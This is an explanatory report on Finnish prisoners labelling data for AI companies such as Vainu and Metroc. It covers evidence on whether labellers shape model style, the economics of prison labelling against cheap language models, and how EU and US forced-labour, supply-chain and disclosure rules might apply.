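The most famous claim that a workforce influenced a model concerns the word "delve", which became 10 to 100 times more common in articles on the medical research site PubMed after ChatGPT appeared. In April 2024 the Guardian journalist Alex Hern offered an explanation, which the software developer Willison (2024) summarised on his blog. AI companies send much of their labelling to African countries such as Nigeria, where "delve" is more common in formal English. If labellers there preferred answers that sounded like good English to them, the models would have learned to write that way.

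The theory is plausible, but the evidence for its central claim is poor. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses in scientific writing and looked for them in samples of English from different countries. They did not find the words to be especially common in any variety, although most of the samples were only about a million words each.

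Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked a much larger collection of online news. "Delve into" appeared about 1.5 times per million words between 2018 and 2022, and 4.7 times in 2023. Malaysia, Hong Kong and India were among the places that used it most, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. This doesn't quite refute the theory, because Hern had business English in mind rather than news writing. But the best-documented African team to work for OpenAI, at Sama in Nairobi, sorted abusive passages for a filter, which would not have taught ChatGPT a writing style.

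There is better evidence on the separate question of whether human feedback caused the overuse at all. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after training on human preferences. When both continued the same scientific abstracts, the later version used "nuanced" about 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one. The two versions also differ in other ways, so the researchers ran an experiment too.

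The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa, to resemble the people who often label data. Each participant chose between pairs of abstracts on the same subject, one of which had many of the words that the later Llama version favours. After the researchers excluded 187 people, mostly for failing attention checks, the remaining participants chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

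This preference is slight, but training can magnify it. In the Bradley-Terry model, 52.4% corresponds to a score difference of about 0.10. Developers normally penalise a model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Under the standard formula, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(d/β), where d is the score difference and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.6. A model that was equally likely to write either abstract would then write the one with the favoured words 72% of the time.

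The experiment included nobody from Europe or North America, so it can't show that African labellers like these words more than other people do. Juzek and Ward suggest that the task itself may be responsible. Someone skimming unfamiliar text may treat impressive words as a sign of quality. Age is another possible explanation, since labellers tend to be young and most of the words were already becoming more common before chatbots.

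If labellers favour words like "nuanced" because they are skimming, working conditions shape the model more than nationality does. Finnish prisoners receive a daily allowance and don't have to hurry as crowd workers on piece rates do, so such words might impress them less. This is speculative, but a company could test it cheaply by giving the same pairs of answers to people with and without a time limit.

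Reward models also learn other preferences unrelated to content. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that the models it tested preferred structured answers, such as those with lists, 89.5% of the time and longer answers 60.1% of the time. It attributes such biases to patterns in the training data. The evidence that human feedback influences what models learn is therefore fairly strong for style, but weaker for moral and political values, where the study by Ali and colleagues is the most direct test.

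The theory about "delve" also had a downside for the people it described. When the investor Paul Graham wrote in 2024 that the word was a sign of ChatGPT, Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school. Some feared that foreign teachers would accuse African students of cheating. Ugwuanyi similarly objects that Hern's article calls the resemblance between African English and AI writing an "indignity".

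### Written principles and AI judges

Developers now rely less on ordinary labellers for a model's values. In one method, a language model, rather than a person, compares the answers. Coyne cites early studies in which this worked about as well as human feedback or better, at much lower cost. In a version called Constitutional AI, developers write down principles and a model applies them. Ghafouri and colleagues add that training increasingly relies on tasks with checkable answers, which don't require human preferences. Where a comparison requires expert knowledge, a company has good reason to hire experts.

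Captive workers therefore probably have little influence over the values of the leading chatbots. The people who write the principles have most of that influence. In one variation, a group representing the public chooses the principles instead of the developers.

Ghafouri and colleagues say human judgements are still central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that both AI judges and reward models were skewed towards features such as length and structure. If an AI judge learned its preferences from people's earlier choices, those people could keep influencing new models long after they stopped labelling.

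A small workforce could also matter more in a language with few speakers. Suppose a company wanted preference data for a Finnish chatbot and prisoners made 20 comparisons an hour. The 12 workstations planned for Metroc's project would produce 720 comparisons in a three-hour session. Ali and colleagues had 5,475 ratings for each quality they studied, and parts of that data were enough to move their models by several points. At one session a day, the prisoners could match that total in eight working days.

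### What is lost by leaving prisoners out

Captivity may distort what labellers say. But if companies avoid prisoners altogether, models may learn about punishment, policing and authority only from people who have never been subjected to them.

People often ask chatbots about prison. Someone about to begin a sentence might ask how to prepare, or a mother might ask whether to report a guard who mistreats her son. An answer that tells her to file a complaint may look helpful to most labellers. A labeller who has been in prison might know that the complaint will pass through the same guard's hands, and prefer an answer that suggests a lawyer or an ombudsman.

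Coyne makes a general version of this argument. If labellers are supposed to help designers discover what is harmful, they need to be a diverse group, though not necessarily a representative one, because people in a particular position may be the only ones who can foresee how a decision will harm them. Finland has about 3,900 prisoners among 5.6 million people, so a representative panel of 1,000 Finns would probably include one prisoner or none. A company that wants to hear from prisoners therefore has to recruit them specifically.

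Work on other subjects suggests that relevant experience can improve labels. For *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), Gao, Cruxên and colleagues held workshops in which journalists and activists labelled news reports about violence against women and discussed how to interpret them. They built on research by Patton and others, who had community members with relevant experience help interpret gang-related posts on Twitter. This help revealed meanings in the words, pictures and emojis that the researchers might otherwise have missed.

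Neither project shows that prisoners would judge chatbot answers better than anyone else. A company that asked only prisoners would also leave out other relevant perspectives. Victims of violence, for example, may have a very different view of which answer about parole is harmful, and they have as good a claim to be heard.

Adding a few prisoners to the pool would achieve little if the company took a majority vote. In a group of three labellers with one prisoner, the prisoner's rating would not affect the result whenever the other two agreed. The company would have to keep the individual ratings, as Ali and colleagues did in their most successful version, or look at prisoners' answers separately on subjects where their experience is relevant.

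A prisoner's view of guards is valuable because guards have power over him, but that power is also why he may not state it honestly. Former prisoners are an obvious alternative. They can refuse the work, negotiate their pay and criticise the prison with less to fear, although those still on parole may have reason to be careful. *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* (2026) reports former prisoners' views on parole technology.

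A company might still want current prisoners to answer questions about prison life today. Login codes like Vainu's would give them some anonymity, because neither the company nor the prison staff could link a person to an opinion without the other's help. The codes would protect a prisoner who criticised the guards only if the company never passed individual answers to the prison and no officer could see the screen.

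## Could the practice spread, and which rules would limit it?

No published account describes a Finnish prisoner labelling anything violent or obscene. But Amos Toh, then a researcher at Human Rights Watch, told Wired in 2023 that "we have to think about the precedent it sets". He said companies might come to see prisoners as an untapped supply of labour and send them traumatic material.

Lehtiniemi replied that rules forbid companies from making Finnish prisoners handle toxic materials with their bare hands or take part in harmful medical experiments. He expects the prison's rules to keep out disturbing texts in the same way. He thinks people who assume AI projects always turn out badly overlook how much rules can do, but he still wants close monitoring of any AI work in prisons.

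The comparison with medical experiments is less reassuring than he intends. From the 1950s to the 1970s, researchers at Holmesburg Prison in Philadelphia tested chemicals on prisoners, partly for private companies. The strict American rules that protect prisoners in research came only after people had been hurt.

Lehtiniemi doesn't name the rule that would stop a company from sending disturbing texts. The most likely one is Finland's occupational safety law, which covers mental as well as physical health and applies to prison work. Officials also considered what prisoners would read for Vainu and judged news articles harmless. Such a review works only if officials know which texts the company will send. Metroc continually updates its tasks, so someone at the prison would have to approve each new kind of text as well as the project as a whole.

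A realistic test would be a company that wanted to build a Finnish-language filter for threats and hate speech. It would face the same shortage of Finnish readers that led Vainu to the prisons. The prison service would have to turn away a willing client, and it probably would, judging by how it has run the projects so far.

Oğuz Alyanak made the general point to Min that strict regulation can also hide problems at work. This doesn't contradict Lehtiniemi, since the restrictions that keep harmful clients out of a prison can also stop prisoners' complaints from getting out. Finland's Parliamentary Ombudsman can partly remedy this by inspecting prisons without warning and talking to prisoners in private. An inspector could check Lehtiniemi's claim in an hour or two by asking to see a day's tasks.

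### Prisons with weaker protection

Evidence from other countries bears mainly on Toh's argument, because Toh was worried about where the idea might go, while Lehtiniemi was defending the Finnish prison. American prisons are also closed and full of rules, but those rules did not stop the phone company Securus from training a model on prisoners' calls. Many American prisoners can also be punished for refusing to work. If an American prison agreed to sort descriptions of sexual abuse, a prisoner who couldn't bear the work might have to do it or go to solitary confinement.

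Schools also have a duty to look after people, yet vocational students in China's Zhejiang province screened bloody pictures and nude photographs for the technology company NetEase. An institution protects the people it controls only if it puts their welfare ahead of the client's wishes. The Finnish prison service treats labelling as rehabilitation and can afford to lose the customer. A prison department that relies on the income has a reason to accept more disturbing material, and Oklahoma's may have relied on it when its prisoners digitised yearbooks.

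It is harder to say whether Finland's example would lead other prisons to start. It had an effect within Finland, where the prison service cited Vainu's pilot as evidence that the work suits a prison. Finnish authorities told Min that other Nordic and European countries had asked for advice on the AI work and the Smart Prison. But more than seven years after Vainu's pilot began, nobody seems to have documented a prison abroad copying it. The risk is that a harsher prison system copies the laptop work and cites Finland's reputation, but doesn't let prisoners choose a course instead.

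### Where labelling would pay

Finland has too few prisoners to supply many labellers. Lehtiniemi told Min in 2024 that the country had about 3,000 people in closed prisons, or roughly 50 per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with an average of around 100 in the European Union and 500 to 700 in the United States. Even if all of the roughly 3,900 prisoners Finland held in September 2026 are counted, the rate is only about 70.

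An American programme could be far larger. About 800,000 American prisoners work. If 1% of them labelled data for three hours a day, they would supply 24,000 hours of labelling a day, about as much as 3,200 full-time office workers. The 12 workstations planned for Metroc would supply 36 hours a day.

The Finnish companies Vainu and Metroc went to prisons because they needed Finnish speakers, who are few and expensive to hire. That reason mostly doesn't apply in the countries with the most prisoners, such as the United States, China and Brazil, because companies can easily hire speakers of their languages elsewhere. A company that needs English speakers, for example, can hire people in Kenya, India or the Philippines. Norway, Denmark and Iceland probably have the same language shortage as Finland, but they also have few prisoners.

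A low price could still attract a client. Oklahoma's corrections department received $7.25 an hour for its prisoners' scanning work, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for labelling in Nairobi. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an American prison could undercut an outsourcing firm in East Africa and still keep most of what the client pays.

Public bodies may be more likely customers than AI companies, because American states already buy a lot from their prisons. In *Made in America*, Zalcman (2026) photographed prison-made mattresses in a Mississippi university dormitory and prison-made goalpost padding at an Arkansas school. Prisoners in Georgia make more than 600 pairs of glasses a day for people on public health insurance. A state archive that wanted its scanned records labelled could order the work from prisons in a similar way.

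### How much simple labelling is left

AI models can now do much of the work that Finnish prisoners did. In Hartmann's 2026 study of pronouns, the best model beat the majority vote of the human labellers. Wu, Muldoon and Xia partly blamed better software for the fall in Chinese labellers' wages. Neither study tested Finnish building notices, but deciding whether a notice includes an approved permit is not obviously harder than working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.

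A prison that charges what Vainu offered on Mechanical Turk can't compete with a language model on price. Companies usually charge for using a model by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. If a Finnish article and the instructions come to 3,000 tokens, and the model costs €1 per million tokens, labelling the article would cost €0.003. That is about a hundredth of the €0.30 that Vainu offered.

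A company would still need people to check the model, but not for long. If a model is right about 90% of the time, the number of notices needed to measure its accuracy to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, is:

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² ≈ 864

Three labellers per notice would give about 2,600 answers. Labellers at Metroc's 12 planned workstations could produce them in under four hours at one answer a minute each.

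Prisoners' answers may not even be good enough for this. Suppose each labeller is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently, so that the majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. If a model that is right 94% of the time makes unrelated mistakes, it will agree with that majority on about 85% of yes-or-no questions:

0.896 × 0.94 + 0.104 × 0.06 ≈ 0.85

The company would underrate its model. To check a good model, the company needs fewer answers, but from someone who knows building permits.

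AI companies still need other kinds of human work, such as comparisons that only an expert can make and the judgements for safety training and evaluation that Ghafouri and colleagues described in 2026.

Cheap models therefore make prison labelling of the Finnish kind less likely to spread. They also change what a company might want from a prison. Few closed wards have many building experts or doctors, so the remaining work would mostly be giving opinions on a chatbot's answers and making decisions about abusive material. Prisoners have most reason to hide their honest opinions when judging a chatbot's answers, and they are most likely to come to harm when reviewing abusive material.

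If a client no longer needed simple labelling, a prison service could give prisoners the same reading practice through a course. Keeping the labelling going just for practice would mean pretending that pointless work was useful, and the prisoners would be right to resent it.

### The Council of Europe's recommendation

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5* (2024) covers AI that prison and probation services use, for example to assess risks or monitor offenders. It contains nothing about prisoners who label data for somebody else's AI.

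The drafters must have known about the practice, because one of them, Pia Puolakka, managed Finland's Smart Prison project and has defended the labelling in public. *Draft Committee of Ministers Recommendation CM/Rec(2023)XX* (Klarin, Puolakka and Miró Llinares, 2023) mentions companies that supply "data to feed systems", but only because prisons would use the resulting products. EuroPris' *The Implementation of the Council of Europe Recommendations* (2025) confirms that the same three experts supported the working group behind the final text.

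Metroc therefore has no duties under the recommendation, since its model finds building projects. The recommendation would apply if prisoners labelled data for a tool that prisons use, such as software that flags suspicious phone calls. The prison service would have to vet the company and make clear to it that rehabilitation and public safety come before profit. Independent evaluators would have to check the tool regularly, including for unintended effects. However, the recommendation is not binding and doesn't address whether prisoners should help build a system used to monitor other prisoners.

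Finland could apply the same standards to labelling without waiting for a new text. Regular independent evaluation would be the most useful of them, because no outsider has published measurements of the labels' accuracy or the work's effect on prisoners.

### Is a dataset a product under EU law?

From 14 December 2027, the EU's Forced Labour Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2024/3015*, 2024) will ban from the EU market any products made with forced labour. It will affect prison labelling only if the work counts as forced and the result counts as a product.

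On the first point, the preamble follows the ILO, which asks whether the work is voluntary and resembles free employment. Pay is therefore again the Finnish project's main weakness.

The European Commission published guidelines on the EU Forced Labour Regulation in June 2026. Chambers' *From guidance to enforcement* and Linklaters' *EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026) both list work that follows from a criminal conviction among the exclusions. But the regulation's preamble repeats the ILO's condition that nobody may hire the prisoner out to a company. A company that relies on summaries could easily miss this condition and conclude that all prison work is exempt.

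Whether a dataset counts as a product is less settled. The regulation defines a product as "any item that can be valued in money" and can be bought and sold, and a dataset seems to fit. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice used almost the same definition in a dispute over a sales agent's compensation, and held that downloaded software could count as goods.

There are also reasons to read "product" more narrowly. Slaughter and May's *European Commission publishes guidelines for the Forced Labour Regulation* (2026) reports that the guidelines define the word widely, but the examples it gives are manufactured goods, farm produce and raw materials. A month before the EU adopted the regulation, it adopted a directive on defective products that explicitly covers software, so its lawmakers could have named software in the regulation too. The guidelines do make clear that the regulation excludes services,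 so much depends on whether a company sells a product or a service.

| What the company sells | Would the ban apply if the labelling were forced? |
|---|---|
| Labelling done to order | Probably not, because it is a service |
| Online access to a search engine or chatbot | Probably not, for the same reason |
| A dataset or model, sold as a file | Arguable |
| A car with a model inside it | The car is a product, but it is unclear whether labelling counts as part of making it |

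Metroc sells access to a search engine, so the ban would probably not cover it. The ban is more likely to apply to self-driving cars like those for which Lucy, the Chinese student, labelled videos under threat of losing her diploma. It covers forced labour at any stage of production, including "working or processing related to" a product, and a small component can affect the whole product, as Baker McKenzie (2026) explains. But authorities will choose cases by how severe the abuse is, how many products are on the market and how much of the product was made with forced labour. Labels make up a tiny share of a car, so authorities are unlikely to start with a case like Lucy's.

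The regulation requires a company to keep forced labour out of its products but doesn't prescribe particular checks. The company would normally have 30 to 60 working days to answer an authority's questions. If it sold a dataset labelled in a prison, it would be wise to have consent forms, pay records and evidence that prisoners could have done something else. A Finnish authority would lead an investigation into work at a Finnish prison, so one part of the state would be judging another.

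Linklaters points out that a company faces penalties only for defying a decision to ban its product, not for the forced labour itself. The decision could still be costly, because the seller would have to withdraw the dataset and presumably delete it. If the company hired free workers to label everything again, it could sell the new version, since the regulation treats goods from a new supplier as a different product, but the original would stay banned.

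Anyone can report a suspected case on the Commission's website, but a prisoner who can open only approved sites would need someone outside to file the report.

### American rules on prison-made goods

The U.S. Code's *Prison-Made Goods* chapter makes it a crime to knowingly move prisoner-made goods across state lines or import them. The main exceptions are for goods made for public bodies or by certified programmes. To be certified, a programme must pay prisoners the prevailing wage for similar work, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Prison Industry Enhancement Certification Program (PIECP)*.

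The ban on interstate trade in prison-made products covers goods, wares and merchandise. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Prison Industry Enhancement Certification Program Guideline* (1999) describes certification as lifting limits on the sale of "prison-made goods". Labelling data to order looks like a service, as does answering phones, which American prisoners have done for private companies for years. A company that buys labels from a prison therefore probably doesn't need a supplier that pays normal wages, as it would if it sold prison-made chairs in another state.

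The Tariff Act of 1930 raises a similar problem. It bans imports of goods made by convict or forced labour, but Quinn (2024), in *Updating human rights law necessary to combat "digital forced labor"*, writes that it is unclear whether the ban covers data, which suppliers can email instead of shipping through a port. A 2015 federal appeals court ruling strongly suggests that it does not. In a case about digital models of teeth sent from Pakistan to Texas, the court held that "articles" in another section of the Act means physical things. On that reasoning, the ban would not stop an American company from receiving labels made by Finnish prisoners over the internet.

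Quinn wants a law that bars AI systems in the United States from using data made with forced labour. She concedes that it would be hard to enforce, since a border officer can't tell from inspecting a model how its data was made. Requiring records of who labelled the data would help more than a ban alone, because investigators could check them.

Members of Congress have so far asked for information by letter, which companies don't have to answer. In 2023 Senator Ed Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal wrote to nine technology companies for details of their labellers' conditions, as Chang reported. They declared that "tech companies must not build AI on the backs of exploited workers".

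### The EU's AI Act and supply-chain laws

The EU's AI Act covers labelling mainly as a matter of data quality. Developers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must manage how they collect and label training data, look for biases that could harm people, and keep errors to a minimum. They must also describe the labelling procedure in their technical documentation. A company that used prisoners' labels in such a system would need evidence that the labels were accurate, and neither Vainu nor Metroc has published any.

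These requirements do not set labellers' pay or cover whether labellers could refuse the work. The documentation also goes to authorities rather than the public. Metroc's search engine for building projects is very unlikely to count as high-risk, so the company would probably not have to produce the documentation. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, but it covers where the content came from, not the working conditions of the people who labelled it.

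Supply-chain laws are more relevant to labellers. Laws in Germany, France and Norway, and a newer EU directive, require large companies to check their suppliers for human rights abuses. GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), a report for Germany's development agency, argues that these laws fit data work badly. Their inspections are designed for factories that inspectors can visit, while labelling often passes through several firms to people working alone at home.

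That criticism does not apply to a prison, which has an address and keeps lists of who works there. A large German company that bought labels directly from a prison would have to assess the risk of abuse each year and offer a complaints procedure that the prisoners could use. If it bought them through a labelling platform, it would normally have to investigate the prison only after learning of a possible violation. Norway's law lets members of the public ask a company about working conditions and gives the company three weeks to reply. GIZ notes that the reply need not include details such as pay per task.

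Small companies mostly fall outside these laws, so they rarely have a duty to investigate the living conditions of the people who label their data. They are also the companies most likely to need a few hundred hours of work reading Finnish text, and both buyers of prison labels in Finland were small.

### Voluntary standards

Voluntary standards can cover small companies, but only those that choose to follow them. Fairwork assesses firms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, and offers a certificate for AI companies. A company that buys labels made by Finnish prisoners would almost certainly fail on pay. It would also struggle on contracts, since the prisoners have no contract with the company, and on representation, unless the prison let labellers choose someone to speak for them.

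The Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that several large technology companies founded in 2016, has published guidelines for companies that buy labelling. They advise a company to:

- pay at least a local living wage
- run a pilot before the full project
- choose workers who suit the task
- test the instructions
- give workers a regular way to communicate with the company

Metroc's project began as a pilot and gave labellers an introduction to the building industry, so it would do fairly well on preparation. It would only partly meet the last guideline, because labellers' questions had to reach the company through work supervisors. The living wage is harder to apply, because prisoners don't pay for food or lodging and the company could argue that €4.62 a day is enough to live on. That argument would use a standard meant to raise pay to justify the lowest pay in Finland. It would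 be fairer to base the living wage on what a free worker in the same town would need.

The Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group that began with electronics companies, addresses prison labour more directly. Its code of conduct bans "involuntary or exploitative" prison labour, including among subcontractors. GIZ doubts that such codes achieve much, because companies have little reason to follow them and nobody enforces them. GIZ also criticises B Corp certification, which rewards companies for good social and environmental performance. Under the older scoring system, a company needed 80 points out of 200 overall, so it could make up for treating workers badly by doing well on the environment. B Lab, which runs the scheme, announced minimum requirements in each area from 2026.

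A prison service is better placed to enforce standards than any of these groups, because a company can't enter without its agreement. The service could write the Partnership on AI's guidelines into the contract, along with a ban on disturbing material and a right to end the work if the tasks change. Finland may already have such clauses, but it hasn't published its contracts with Vainu or Metroc.

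### What a dataset should disclose about its labellers

The buyer of a dataset would not learn from any of these rules that prisoners had labelled it, but could learn it from the dataset's documentation. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, that every dataset come with answers to a standard list of questions, including who collected the data and how much they were paid.

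A company could answer that question truthfully without revealing that prisoners did the labelling. It could write that "a Finnish public-sector supplier" did the work at the usual market price per task. Documentation should therefore give the supplier's name, the labellers' legal position, what the client paid, what each labeller received, and the conditions that affect the quality of the labels. Much of this information is already public for Metroc's project.

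| What to disclose | What is public about Metroc's project |
|---|---|
| Who the labellers were and who chose them | Prisoners, chosen by prison staff |
| What the client paid | Not public |
| What the labeller received | €4.62 a day, by one prisoner's account |
| What happened to people who declined | They could choose another activity; no figures |
| What labellers knew about the purpose | They took an introductory course, but one was unsure |
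| Hours and targets | About three hours with a break; no quota |
| Contact between labellers | Three to a room |
| Whether they could look things up | Not described |
| How they could question a task | Through a supervisor, as far as anyone has reported |
| Accuracy, agreement and number of answers per item | Not public |
| Any disturbing material, and support for labellers | None reported |

The company could fill most of the gaps in an afternoon from records it presumably has. The prison service would have to supply the figures on people who declined, which would be the most valuable addition.

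For preference data, the company should also release each person's answers separately and record whether an official could see them. Anyone who later uses the data could then test whether prisoners' choices differed from other people's, or exclude the prisoners' answers.

Disclosure carries a risk for the prisoners. Only 11 women had labelled for Metroc in Hämeenlinna when the prison service reported on the work in 2023, so a datasheet listing their ages, education and sentence lengths could identify some of them. A buyer would need to know only the country and the type of prison. Details that could identify a person should be available only to researchers or inspectors with a reason to see them.
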